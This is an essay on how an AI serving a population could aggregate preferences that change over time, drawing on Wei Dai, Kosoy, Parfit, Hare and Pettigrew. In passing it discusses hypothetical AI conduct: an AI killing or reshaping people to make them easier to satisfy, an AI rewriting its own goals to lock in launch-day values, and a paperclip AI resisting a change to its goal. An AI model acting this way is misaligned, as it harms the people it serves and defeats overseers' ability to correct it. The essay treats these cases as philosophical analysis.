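# Changing Preferences and an AI That Serves Everyone: Should Your Future Self's Wishes Count?

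## How an AI would combine people's preferences, and why the date matters

Preference aggregation combines many people's rankings of outcomes into a single ranking. Voting theorists and welfare economists study it for elections and public policy. Anyone building an artificial intelligence to act for a whole population faces the same problem, because the AI needs a single standard for comparing its possible actions. One proposal is to give the AI a single utility function based on people's preferences. But those preferences change as people age, and the population's membership changes too, so the builder must choose a date for the preferences as well as whose to include.

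### What goes into the sum

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them, not by how much pleasure they would bring. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* follows the philosopher Richard Brandt in holding that a desire is fulfilled when the desired event occurs. Suppose someone wants the rhino to survive. If the last rhinos die, that preference is frustrated, even if the person never finds out and feels no worse. An AI that served preferences in this sense could not satisfy this one by hiding the news.

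A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for what the person prefers. Write uᵢ(x) for the number that person i gives to outcome x. The aggregate is one utility function built from many people's, and the simplest way to build it is a weighted sum:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

In a weighted sum, the weights a₁ to aₙ set how much each person counts. The main alternative is bargaining, in which the AI picks the outcome that people would settle on if each could hold out for something better. The date matters under both methods, but the problem is easier to follow in a sum.

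Adding numbers from different people makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each of them. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives the example of a lecturer who would like to cycle to his office because the weather is beautiful. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting there and want him to come quickly, by car. His preference for cycling has strength +4, and theirs against it have strengths −3 and −2. The total is −1, so he should drive. If all of the lecturer's numbers are multiplied by one and a half, he still ranks every option the same way and makes the same choices, but the total becomes 6 − 5 = +1 and he should cycle. The answer therefore depends on the unit, which the lecturer's ranking alone cannot fix. Rabinowicz calls the assumption of a common scale highly contentious but grants it for the sake of argument.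 It has to be granted here too, because without it an AI could not add up people's preferences at any date.

### Changes of mind that matter and changes that do not

Much of what looks like a change in preference is a change in beliefs or circumstances. A woman who takes up running to be healthy gives it up when she learns that it is ruining her knees. Her beliefs about running have changed, but she still wants to be healthy. She wants heating in January and none in July because the weather is different, though she wants a comfortable room all year. An AI with a fixed utility function can handle both cases, as long as the function ranks outcomes such as health and comfort. The AI only has to revise its estimate of which actions lead to those outcomes.

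The date starts to matter when a person's ultimate wants change. Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, describes a man who sets himself goals in his youth and achieves them all. In old age he looks back with disgust, convinced that he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. Bricker asks how anyone could judge whether this man lived prudently, when his early and late ideas of a good life give opposite verdicts. If the old man has merely learned a new fact, say that his great rival cheated, then better information would have spared him the trouble. The case is harder if he has the same facts but now cares about other things, because no amount of information at twenty would have settled the matter. A builder will often be unable to tell which has happened, and real changes of heart usually contain some of both.

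Describing changing preferences requires two dates, the date when someone has a preference and the date the preference is about. R. M. Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher, introduced labels for this in *Moral Thinking* (1981). A now-for-now preference is what a person wants now about now. A now-for-then preference is what they want now about a later time, and a then-for-then preference is what they will want at that later time about that time. Rønnow-Rasmussen, who writes "now-for-future" where Hare has "now-for-then", gives the example of someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later on, even if they have become selfish by then. The wish to give is a now-for-then preference, and the later reluctance is a then-for-then preference about the same act.

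Hare required that we always have an overriding preference now for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, as Hajdin (1990) notes in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*. Under this requirement, the would-be donor's present wish about his later conduct has no weight of its own against what he will want when the time comes. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc, a device for getting rid of now-for-then preferences that would otherwise cause trouble.

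Counting past preferences without conditions causes problems. In another of Rønnow-Rasmussen's cases, Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling. She has recently changed her mind and shows some interest in a sale, but her new preference is weaker than the old one was. If only the strength of a preference counts and not its date, Tom ought to keep the house against his sister's current wish, because of one she no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this hard to accept, and most readers probably will too. But a rule that excluded every past preference would also exclude deathbed wishes, since the person who had the wish is dead by the time anyone can carry it out, and few people think those wishes count for nothing.

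### Three sums

The clearest statement of what this means for an AI comes from an online discussion of preference utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall. In May 2007 a user called DanielLC raised a question on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians. If the aim is to make preferences and the universe coincide, he asked, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences than the universe? Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, took up the question on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, and imagined a superintelligent machine programmed with the theory. He considered three ways of adding up people's preferences. Each ranks world-histories, meaning complete courses of events from beginning to end, but they differ in whose ratings they count.

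His first formula, which I'll call the everyone-ever sum, adds up the ratings of everyone who exists at any time in the history. A powerful enough AI could raise this sum by killing people and replacing them with others who are easier to please. Suppose two people are alive, and each rates the best future the AI can arrange for them at 3, for a total of 6. The AI could instead kill them and create five people who rate their world at 10. The two victims also belong to that history, so their ratings count too, but even if each rates it at −10, the total is 50 − 20 = 30. It would be easier for the AI to leave the world as it is and persuade the two people to rate it at 9, which would raise the total to 18, provided that the sum uses their ratings from after the persuasion.

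One LessWrong reader, Hal Finney, was not much alarmed by the persuasion. He thought people were probably hard to persuade beyond a certain point, and noted a long tradition of advice to enjoy life as one finds it. Wei Dai answered that if persuasion had such limits, the AI would modify people physically.

The second formula is meant to remove this temptation. At each decision, the AI adds up the ratings of the people who exist at that time. It then gets no credit for creating replacements, because they do not exist when it decides whether to create them, while the people it would have to kill do. It also gets no credit for persuading people if it uses everyone's ratings as they stand before it acts. The drawback is that, as people die and others are born, the AI will work for one set of aims this decade and another in the next. It might spend years on a project and later spend more years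 undoing it, with each step right by the standard of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general pattern as a series of choices that each seem perfectly suited to one's concerns and together serve them badly.

The third formula always uses the people who existed at one fixed date, T₀. Wei Dai argued that an AI that started with the moving sum would switch to this formula if it could inspect and change its own program. He did not propose the formula as an improvement.

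### Why the AI might rewrite itself

Suppose people alive today rate a future in which a forest still stands in thirty years at 10, and one in which houses have replaced it at 0. By then other people will have taken their place, and they will rate the forest at 3 and the houses at 9. An AI that uses the moving sum can foresee this. If it leaves its program alone, it will serve the later people when their time comes and cut down the forest. If it rewrites itself today to serve today's people permanently, the forest will remain. It has to compare these futures using its current function, which gives the forest 10 and the houses 0. So it rewrites itself, and T₀ is the moment when it does.

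Mitchell Porter, commenting on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, replied that an AI would rewrite its utility function this way only if it were "badly programmed". The AI's original function depends on time, while the proposed replacement keeps the function's time-0 value for all later times. Porter pointed out that these are two different functions and that they give different totals to the same future. The argument for rewriting relies on the phrase "current utility function", which is ambiguous when the function varies with time.

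The forest example illustrates his point. Suppose the AI scores each period of the future by the function that will be in force then. The later decades get 9 if the AI keeps its program and builds the houses, and 3 if it rewrites itself and saves the trees. An AI that scores futures this way has no reason to change its own code.

Porter is right that a changing function does not by itself give an AI a reason to rewrite itself. The reason arises when the AI also ranks the whole future by today's version of the function, as it does under Wei Dai's second formula. That formula gives an entire history one number, based on the preferences of the people alive when the AI decides. Porter's well-programmed AI instead chooses today's actions partly by how well they will please people who do not yet exist. One objection in the same thread was that this directly contradicts a rule that counts only people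 who exist now. Porter's approach also brings back the old temptation to shape people's preferences, since the AI's actions partly determine who will be alive in thirty years and what they will care about. DanielLC raised more or less the same question: if the AI could raise a generation that rated bare concrete at 10, concrete would beat the houses at 9.

A builder could try to avoid both problems with an AI that acts on today's function and ignores its own future decisions. Such an AI would have no reason to rewrite itself, but it would plan poorly, because it could not predict whether it would dig up a sapling ten years after planting it. The self-rewriting argument therefore holds for the moving sum as Wei Dai wrote it, in an AI that plans ahead and can alter itself. Porter's reply shows that a builder could write the sum differently, and that doing so changes the AI's goal.

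Wei Dai was unhappy with this conclusion. An AI that has fixed its date is consistent, in that it no longer has any reason to change itself, but he doubted that many utilitarians would want whoever happened to be alive at some arbitrary moment to shape the whole future of the universe. His worry is close to what others call lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. He turned to the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted to include the preferences of everybody, past, future and merely possible. That would remove the date but leave the weights undecided, and equal weights don't work. A commenter called RobinZ observed that for every logically possible utility function there is another with exactly the opposite preferences, so they all cancel out. Hanson answered that this made the sum impotent rather than wrong, and that one would break the tie by favouring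 the possible creatures that existing creatures would like to see exist. On that answer, those who already exist decide who joins them, so the result depends on the date again.

### The same problem inside one life

The difficulty would arise even if no one were born or died. A commenter called LauraABJ told Wei Dai that there was "a far worse problem" than disagreement between generations: the same person wants very different things depending on surroundings and brain chemistry. A friend of hers who had been addicted to heroin recalled watching himself fail out of school and waste away, and not minding as long as there was more of the drug. She feared that an AI that kept maximising whatever people had come to want would, after a few rounds of change, lead everyone to some equivalent of heroin addiction. But she also thought that holding the AI to the wants of people living today would leave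 no room for growth.

Another commenter proposed what they called a simple hack: the AI would judge each decision by what people want at that moment and get no credit for changing what they want. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe, for example, by what the tribe wants now, and after industrialisation it would go by the tribe's new wants. The AI's goal can therefore change even if the tribe's members stay the same. Another reader asked what would stop the AI from immediately modifying itself to care only about the wants people had at that point. This is Wei Dai's argument with the population held constant, and the commenter who proposed the hack conceded that it did not work as they had hoped.

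Philosophers who write on well-being had considered similar problems without reference to AI. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. If she goes to Oxford she will prefer the academic life, and if she goes to Sweden she will prefer the fiddle. In a second case, someone will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. Bykvist sets out such cases in grids of numbers, where each row gives the person's attitudes in one possible life and each column stands for a life those attitudes are about. One grid that fits the career choice has the row 0, −2 for the first life and the row 6, 8 for the second, so she prefers whichever life she gets. Bykvist is looking for a stable standard of how well a life goes, when the preferences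 that are supposed to set the standard can change.

In Bykvist's cases, the choice itself causes the preference. For simplicity, he also assumes that a person's attitudes stay equally strong throughout any one life, so he leaves aside conflicts between earlier and later wants. Someone building an AI has to deal with those conflicts, and a simpler example isolates them.

Mara is one of the people the AI serves. The AI must choose today whether she will have a quiet life or a public one starting in ten years, and it cannot change the choice later. Today she rates the quiet life 10 and the public life 0. In ten years she will rate the quiet life 2 and the public life 8.

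| | Quiet life, from year ten | Public life, from year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's rating today | 10 | 0 |
| Mara's rating in ten years | 2 | 8 |

The upper row holds her now-for-then preferences and the lower row her then-for-then preferences. The AI knows both. We assume that her preferences will change whichever life the AI picks, and that the AI does nothing to cause the change. Mara will not have learned any new fact about quiet or public lives in the meantime, but she will care about different things. We also have to assume that the numbers share a scale, so that her 8 in ten years is a slightly weaker preference than her 10 today. The example of the lecturer and his students needed the same assumption for three people on one afternoon, and it is no safer for one woman at two dates. Bykvist considers comparisons of preference strength between a person's possible selves controversial,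 and his main argument does not rely on them.

Mara's case shows that each person's term in the sum needs a date. The sum must use uᵢ,ₜ(x), the rating that person i gives to outcome x at time t, instead of uᵢ(x). Wei Dai's formulas specify which people to include, but Mara is alive at both dates, so the formulas don't by themselves specify which of her ratings to use. Today she rates the quiet life 10 points higher than the public life, but in ten years she will rate the public life 6 points higher.

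Some people think the AI should go by today's ratings and whatever Mara now wants for her later self. Others think both rows should count in their own right. A third view is that the AI should serve at each moment what she wants at that moment, but this is awkward when it has to choose ten years early. A fourth is that the later row should count only if the change behind it was of the right sort. These views don't all lead to the same life for Mara.

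## The view that present preferences settle it

On the present-preference view, the AI should choose by what Mara wants today, when she rates the quiet life 10 and the public life 0. The ratings she will give in ten years matter only as far as she now wants them to. She may want this strongly, since people often care now whether they will be content later, which is why they pay into pensions and hesitate to get tattoos.

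The case for the view starts from the idea that people can only base decisions on what they care about now. If Mara takes her later wishes into account, she does so because she now cares about them, and it is hard to see what would move her to do it if she didn't. One commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* applied this to AI, writing that people "already care deeply about their future selves", so a builder need not add later selves to the utility function to make sure they count. The commenter thought that adding anything beyond what people now care about would be as arbitrary as maximising the utility function of a random paperclip-making AI.

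The student who began the LessWrong discussion *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* was about to start a mathematics degree in order to teach, but had begun to wonder whether to work on AI instead. Their aims had changed before, and they had once preferred neurosurgery to teaching mathematics. They gave the example of someone who accepts a loss of 50 units of utility today to gain 1 on every day that follows. The trade breaks even after fifty days, unless the person wakes up tomorrow no longer valuing the daily gain. The student asked whether the utility function someone has when they choose deserves some preferred status.

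Another user replied by imagining a threat to sneak into someone's house that night and rewire their brain so that they became bent on mass murder. Anyone who believed the threat, the commenter argued, would tell someone who could stop them rather than buy knives for their future self's convenience. The commenter concluded that "what you care about is what you care about now". That can include wanting your future desires to be fulfilled, but this wish has to compete with the other things you care about. The commenter felt the same about future generations, and would help them if they wanted to do nothing but paint eggs, though that would be a little disappointing, but not if they wanted to torture innocent people.

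The student wasn't satisfied. Nobody has grounds for forcing sushi on another person who enjoys steak, and the student felt that future selves deserved the same courtesy. The commenter answered that other people count for you because you care about them, and that there is no "universal magic register" of things that count.

### Kosoy's version: the people alive at launch

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has worked out a version of the view for a whole population. In her proposal, the AI picks an outcome by bargaining among its "users", who are "people living during the AI launch, and only them". The proposal assumes that everyone dies if the users cannot agree. Their bargain settles the future permanently, at least as a mathematical ideal that a real system would approximate. People who come into existence later take no part in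 it. If existing people want later people to have good lives, their utility functions already include that wish, and the AI will act on it.

Kosoy accepts that this has a drawback. She imagines a private utopia for each user as a lower bound on what the bargain would achieve. The AI would stop users from simulating other existing people without their consent, but a user could still create a population of low-status people to dominate. She grants that this can be bad but says she would still prefer it to extinction.

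She gives two reasons for counting only the living. An AI can have access and "stable pointers" only to people who exist, and only existing people have to agree before anyone can launch it. Both reasons concern people who are not yet born, but Mara in ten years is already one of the users.

A pointer, in this sense, is whatever in the AI's program picks out a particular person so that the AI can work out what that person wants. A pointer can't pick out anyone unborn, but a pointer to Mara today picks out the same human being who will be there in ten years. The AI has to predict her later preferences, so it has reason to be cautious about the lower row of her table when its prediction is uncertain, but not to ignore that row when it knows the numbers, as it does in the example. The word "stable" may carry over better to Mara's case. If the AI goes by whatever she wants at each moment, its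 own actions will partly determine what she wants, but they can't change what she wanted on the day of the launch.

The argument from agreement applies fully here too, because only the Mara of today can refuse to back the launch. Her later self can object only afterwards, when it will be too late. But the argument also applies to too many other people. Babies alive on the day of the launch cannot agree to it, yet Kosoy's definition makes them users. Strictly speaking, a launch needs the agreement only of the builders and anyone able to stop them. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* asked why the AI should consider anybody except its builders, other than through the builders' concern for others.

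In the same thread Robin Hanson defended what he calls dealism, which treats moral questions as questions about what deal to strike. Creatures get weight in a deal because they have something to offer, or because others with something to offer care about them. But Hanson also warned that a narrow deal may lead people to ignore first possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then perhaps people with low IQs, until only the values of "you and your friends on the project" remain. Other commenters thought that weighting people by what they can offer or threaten amounted to saying that might is right.

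The need for agreement explains why a builder would in practice bargain with living people, though some critics worry about how much power this leaves with a minority who refuse to share any with later people. But it is a weak argument against giving weight to Mara's later wishes, because a builder strong enough to go ahead without her could use the same argument to ignore her present wishes too.

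### Parfit's present-aim theory

The closest philosophical theory to this view is the present-aim theory, which Parfit (1984) contrasted with the self-interest theory in *Reasons and Persons*. According to the self-interest theory, a rational person aims at whatever will make their own life as a whole go best. *Parfit's P* notes that Parfit thought most people had believed this for more than two thousand years. According to the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires they have when they act. The instrumental version counts those desires as they are, while the deliberative version counts the desires the person would have if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit preferred a critical version, in which some desires are irrational and give no reason to act, and others may be rationally required.

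Parfit uses an example to distinguish the present-aim theory from the view that people should look after only their present selves. A man in agony can endure one more minute and then be free of pain for ever, or press a button that stops the pain at once but brings it back within a few minutes for another fifty years. If only the quality of his present state of mind mattered, he ought to press the button, which is absurd. The present-aim theory does not have this result, because he now strongly wants to avoid fifty years of agony. Parfit adds that the critical version of the theory could even require everyone to be equally concerned about all parts of their life, as long as this need not be their strongest concern.

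Parfit argues for the theory by comparing "I" with "now". A self-interest theorist lets Mara ignore other people's desires but not her own desires from other times. Parfit thinks this combination is unstable. If she can fairly ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, she can also ask why she should give up what she values now for something she will value later. He argues that if a reason can have force for only one person, it can have force for that person at only one time. He quotes Bernard Williams's claim that "the correct perspective on one's life is from now".

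Parfit was writing about what it is rational for a person to do, and in his theory a reason that Mara has today need not be a reason for anybody else. Her reasons therefore bear on the AI's choice only if it is acting on her behalf, which is easy to grant for an AI built to serve people. But Parfit also says that a person loses such a reason if their aim changes, so once Mara's aims have changed, the theory will support her new ones. It favours the quiet life in her case because the AI has to choose today. It does not support an AI that still consults launch-day preferences when it makes a new decision thirty years later. Kosoy's proposal avoids this difficulty because, in the ideal case, the AI makes a single decision at launch that covers everything afterwards, but this means deciding many things on the first day that could have waited.

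### How much weight Mara gives her later self

The formula for the view needs one new number. The deference weight, λ, is how much Mara now cares about satisfying her later preferences, whatever these turn out to be. It runs from 0, if she doesn't care at all, to 1, if she cares about nothing else. Each life then gets the score

score = (1 − λ) × present rating + λ × later rating

With Mara's ratings put in, the scores are

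quiet life: (1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 2 = 10 − 8λ

public life: (1 − λ) × 0 + λ × 8 = 8λ

The public life wins if 8λ is greater than 10 − 8λ, that is, if λ is greater than 0.625.

| λ | Quiet life | Public life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |

The threshold is above one half because Mara's present preference is stronger than her later one. Today the quiet life leads by 10 points, and in ten years the public life will lead by 6, so λ has to exceed 10/(10 + 6). The present ratings must leave out her concern for her later preferences, or the formula would count it twice.

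On this view, λ is a fact about Mara as she is today, so the builder has to find it out rather than choose it. If her λ is 0, her later ratings count for nothing. Someone who thinks that every period of her life counts in its own right might use the same arithmetic, but would choose the weights on moral grounds and apply them whether Mara liked them or not.

Economists have used a similar weight. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to their current worldview relative to the one they anticipate. In the paper's appendix, λ is the weight on the worldview the person starts with, so it runs in the opposite direction to Mara's λ. People in the model also have some choice about which worldview to adopt,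 whereas Mara's change will happen whatever anyone does.

If the change were uncertain, the AI could average the possible later ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* proposed something like this, with a probability for each utility function the person might come to have. If Mara has a three-in-four chance of changing as described and a one-in-four chance of staying as she is, her expected later rating is 4 for the quiet life and 6 for the public one. The scores become 10 − 6λ and 6λ, and the threshold rises to about 0.83. Even someone who defers a lot to their later self should hesitate to give up what they want now for a change that may not happen.

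### Deference with and without conditions

Most people would want to say under what conditions their later preferences should count, and a single number leaves that out. Mara might want her later preferences to be given weight whatever they turn out to be, only if nobody has manipulated her, or not at all.

Suppose her λ is 0.75. If her deference is unconditional, the public life scores 6 and the quiet life 4. Now suppose her deference is conditional, and the AI learns that her change of heart will be caused by an organisation that is short of people for public posts and has found a way to make people want them. Her condition isn't met, so λ drops to 0 for this change, and the quiet life scores 10 and the public life 0. Her present and future ratings of the two lives are the same in both cases, so to serve someone whose deference is conditional, the AI has to know how a preference will come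 about as well as what it will be.

The threat of rewiring into a murderer shows that few people defer unconditionally, but they might be objecting either to a burglar tampering with their brain or to the prospect of wanting to kill. Hardly anyone would prepare to satisfy a wish to kill even if it were going to develop slowly and naturally with age. The same commenter gave a milder example, of a man who wants to climb Everest and learns that someone will rewire him to enjoy lying on a sofa. That taste harms nobody, but he may still refuse to give it any weight. The student was puzzled that a change built up from many small experiences seemed welcome even if they didn't understand it, while one imposed by an alien force seemed bad even if they understood it perfectly. They suspected an inconsistency, but on the present-preference view there need not be one, because people may attach whatever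 conditions they like to their deference. The filtering view instead requires a later preference to meet some standard, whether or not the person now cares about it.

The other extreme is not to defer to future preferences at all. A third commenter imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and learns that someone will change its goal in a year or two. It would first try to prevent the change. If it couldn't, it might pay someone to kill it later unless it made a certain number of paperclips each year, or put its money in an account that would open only once it had made them. Failing that, it would make as many as it could while it still wanted to. The commenter suggested that people who fear losing their present aims could similarly write down what they want and read it every day, recruit others to the cause, or bind themselves with bets, although the bets were likely to backfire by making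 them hate the task. The commenter also warned that anyone who took this advice might be very unhappy once their wants had changed.

### The person who cares nothing for their later self

Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the boy's λ is 0, an AI that followed the present-preference view would have no reason for his sake to keep cigarettes from him. Many people will think such an AI abandons the man he will become.

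A defender might answer that rationality requires the boy to care about his future, as the critical version of the present-aim theory seems to allow. Parfit considered this answer and gave it up. He held that one of our reasons for caring about our own future is psychological connectedness (the memories, intentions and traits that link us to our later selves). These links weaken over the decades, and he thought it could not be irrational to care less when a reason for caring is weaker. He decided instead that great imprudence is morally wrong. He held that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", and that if it would be wrong to treat someone else in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat one's own later self that way.

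Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, joked that feckless readers hoping to be freed from prudence would be disappointed to find that imprudence was immoral after all. He also asked, more seriously, why a metaphysical theory about what persons really are should change how people feel and act if their experiences are closely bound together and give them a strong sense of being one person. His doubt counts against treating the old man as a stranger to the boy. It does not justify ignoring the old man, since ignoring one's own later suffering is, if anything, stranger than ignoring someone else's. Whether the duty to care comes from reason or from morality, it does not come from what the boy now wants, so a defender who appeals to it has abandoned the present-preference view.

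A better reply for the defender is that other people care about the boy. Suppose Mara's λ is 0, so that her own preferences favour the quiet life by 10 points, and that each of her friends, for her later self's sake, favours the public life by 2 points. Five friends would produce a tie, and six would decide it for the public life. But this reply doesn't help a person with few friends. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* made a similar point about future generations, observing that many people alive now happen to have altruistic preferences that could include future people, who will be lucky if the people alive now get their way.

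Under Kosoy's bargaining scheme the friends would find it harder to help. She wants to prevent a crowd from bargaining for the suffering of someone it hates, so in a first round of bargaining the AI replaces each user's utility function u with

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

where xᵢ stands for user i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and y for things that nobody observes directly. In other words, the AI judges each outcome for user i as if all the other users were having exactly the experiences that i would like them to have. This removes the crowd's malice, but it also removes any concern that Mara's friends have for her later experiences. The result of this round becomes the fallback for a second round, in which the AI uses everyone's real utility functions. The friends can then argue for the public life, but they would have to offer Mara something else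 worth at least the 10 points she would lose.

If, as the commenter said, people already care deeply about their future selves, then perhaps very few have a λ of 0 and the objection rarely applies. When it does apply, a defender of the view can't answer it by appealing only to the person's own preferences, and has to accept the result.

### People with no settled view

Someone asked to put a number on how much their later preferences should count would probably not know what to say. They may never have thought about it, and their answer may change after a visit to an elderly relative. A commenter in the student's thread thought that people were more like state machines, devices that switch from one setting to another, than like things with utility functions.

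The vagueness is harmless if everything Mara says and does suggests a λ between 0.2 and 0.5, because she then gets the quiet life whatever the exact figure. The vagueness is a problem only if the range includes 0.625, in which case the AI might look at her behaviour for more evidence. Kosoy takes a person's true values to be the ones that make the person seem most like a rational agent, and an AI could estimate λ in the same way, as part of the best explanation of how Mara lives. But behaviour is poor evidence for λ. If Mara saves very little, she may not care much about her later wishes, she may expect to want little when she is older, or she may find it hard to save.

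Some defenders might say that a person with no view about their later preferences has a λ of 0, but that would treat not having thought about the question as not caring. A default of 0.5 sounds fairer, but whoever sets the default is still making Mara's choice for her, using a number that is not one of her preferences. A default of 0.5 gives her the quiet life by 6 to 4, while a default of 0.7 gives her the public life by 5.6 to 4.4.

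The AI could instead ask what λ Mara would have if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly, as in the deliberative version of Parfit's theory. This should help if she already has a confused or badly informed view. If she has no view yet, careful thought could lead her either way, depending on what she thinks about first, even if she predicts her later wants perfectly. When a decision can wait, it is sensible to wait and let her make up her mind, but the AI has to choose her life today. Present preferences will therefore sometimes fail to settle the matter, though this does not refute the view.

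### What guides a decision and what justifies it

Even if people can decide only by what they now care about, it doesn't follow that only present preferences matter morally. A doctor can prescribe only on the basis of what she now believes, but whether the prescription is right depends on the patient's illness. Similarly, Mara's present concerns can guide her decision without justifying it.

Parfit says that when he helps someone in need, his reason is usually that the person needs help, not that he wants to help. He adds that a reason may still depend on a desire. For example, a book's account of the causes of the First World War gives someone a reason to read it only if they want to know what the causes were. He leaves open the controversial question of whether the reason to help someone in need also depends on a desire. If it does not, the later Mara's wishes could give others a reason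 to act even if nobody now cares about those wishes.

The argument from deciding also applies first to the builder, who is the one deciding. The builder can act only on present concerns, but those may include Mara at both ages, and the builder may want an AI that gives weight to both rows of her table. Someone who builds such an AI because they believe all times count equally is acting on a present concern, just as a defender of the present-preference view would be in building theirs. The premise that people can act only on present concerns is therefore true of everyone in the dispute and cannot show who is right.

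The commenter who denied that there is a universal register of what counts might reply that there is no correct answer, only people who care about various things. If so, the present-preference view is no better founded than its rivals, and the builder may adopt whichever view they care about most.

Another exchange on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* suggests how a defender could do better. One commenter's moral philosophy was that the universe should be made to maximise "my utility". Another replaced "my" with the first commenter's username and said that the principle then sounded silly and arbitrary. If we replace "now" with a date in the same way, the reasonable-sounding "the AI should go by what Mara wants now" becomes "the AI should go by what Mara wants on the first Tuesday in March", which calls for an explanation. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his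 future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. Parfit says that a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

A defender can explain that someone has to choose that Tuesday, and Mara is there to say what she wants for her own life. If the AI overrode her for the sake of wishes she does not yet have, it would be treating her somewhat as a guardian treats a child. This moral argument about who has authority over a life is stronger than the claim that people can act only on present concerns. But in ten years Mara will have the same claim to decide about her life then, and the AI will already have made the choice.

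## The view that every period of a life counts

On the all-times view, the preferences Mara will hold in ten years already count today, because her preferences at each time have weight of their own. The AI should consult both rows of her table, even if she now cares nothing for the later one. The view can therefore protect Parfit's young smoker, whose later suffering matters whether or not he cares about it now. The view's defenders have to explain where this weight comes from and how much each period gets.

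### Why a later reason might already be a reason

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of temporal neutrality, the idea that the timing of a good or bad thing does not in itself affect how much it matters. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner.

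Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons carry over from one time to another. If someone will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, they have a reason to start learning it now. A defender of the present-preference view can say that the traveller takes lessons because they now want the trip to go well. Nagel thought instead that the traveller wants the lessons because they see that they will have a reason to speak Italian. In his view, someone who saw no reason to prepare would be failing to treat the present as one time among others in a single life.

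Neither argument settles Mara's case. Sidgwick was comparing pleasures and pains, but preferences at twenty and sixty can conflict over how to live at forty in a way that pleasures at those ages do not. Nagel's traveller wants the same thing throughout, whereas Mara will change her mind about what makes a good life, as Bricker's disillusioned old man did. Even if her later reason for the public life is already a reason today, she still has to weigh it against her present reason for the quiet one.

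### Hare's requirement of prudence

Hare requires people to give overriding weight to their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. This resolves the conflict because each period is judged only by the preferences the person has during it. Mara's present ratings of 10 and 0 are about a time ten years away, so they don't count, and the public life wins by 8 to 2.

Another part of Hare's theory supports the opposite conclusion. As Rabinowicz explains, Hare thought that anyone who fully knows what they would prefer in a hypothetical situation must now have an equally strong preference about that situation. His reason was that calling someone "I" already expresses special concern for that person's preferences. If we extend this to the future, Mara acquires a present preference of strength 6 for the public life. But she also keeps her preference of strength 10 for the quiet life, so she would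 choose the quiet life if she weighed the two. The public life wins only because the requirement of prudence first removes the stronger preference. This makes Hajdin's worry that the requirement looks ad hoc a serious one. Rabinowicz also doubts the principle about hypothetical preferences, since knowing that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist does not make me now prefer that I cause pain in that situation.

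Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers a similar rule, which scores each moment of a life by what the person wants at that moment. He agrees with it about simple tastes. If he enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays, and a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate, because all week he wants the pleasure of eating it.

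Pettigrew thinks the rule goes wrong in the case of Chinara, who is planning a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have written a book, but she won't much care for the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having written one. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule gives her no reason to write. Pettigrew thinks it would be rational for her to go ahead, since she would spend every day working towards something she valued. He also objects that the rule makes it too easy to choose new values. Under the rule, people should accept any change, however drastic, if their new values would be better satisfied than their present ones.

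### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own theory lets each self (the person as they are at one time) judge the whole outcome, including the parts that fall at other times. The person then chooses by a weighted average of their selves' utilities:

U(x) = α₁u₁(x) + α₂u₂(x) + … + αₙuₙ(x)

Here uₜ(x) is the person's rating of outcome x at time t, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. The formula looks like the sum over different people because Pettigrew treats a life somewhat like a group that must decide together. He averages only the ratings, and takes the probabilities from the person's current beliefs. He reasons that members of a group can complain if a decision-maker uses only the decision-maker's own values, but not if the decision-maker uses the best available estimate of what will happen.

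The average of Mara's two ratings follows the deference formula, with λ replaced by w, the weight on her later self. Equal weights give the quiet life 6 and the public life 4, while a w of 0.75 gives the quiet life 4 and the public life 6. The public life scores higher once w exceeds 0.625, the same threshold as before.

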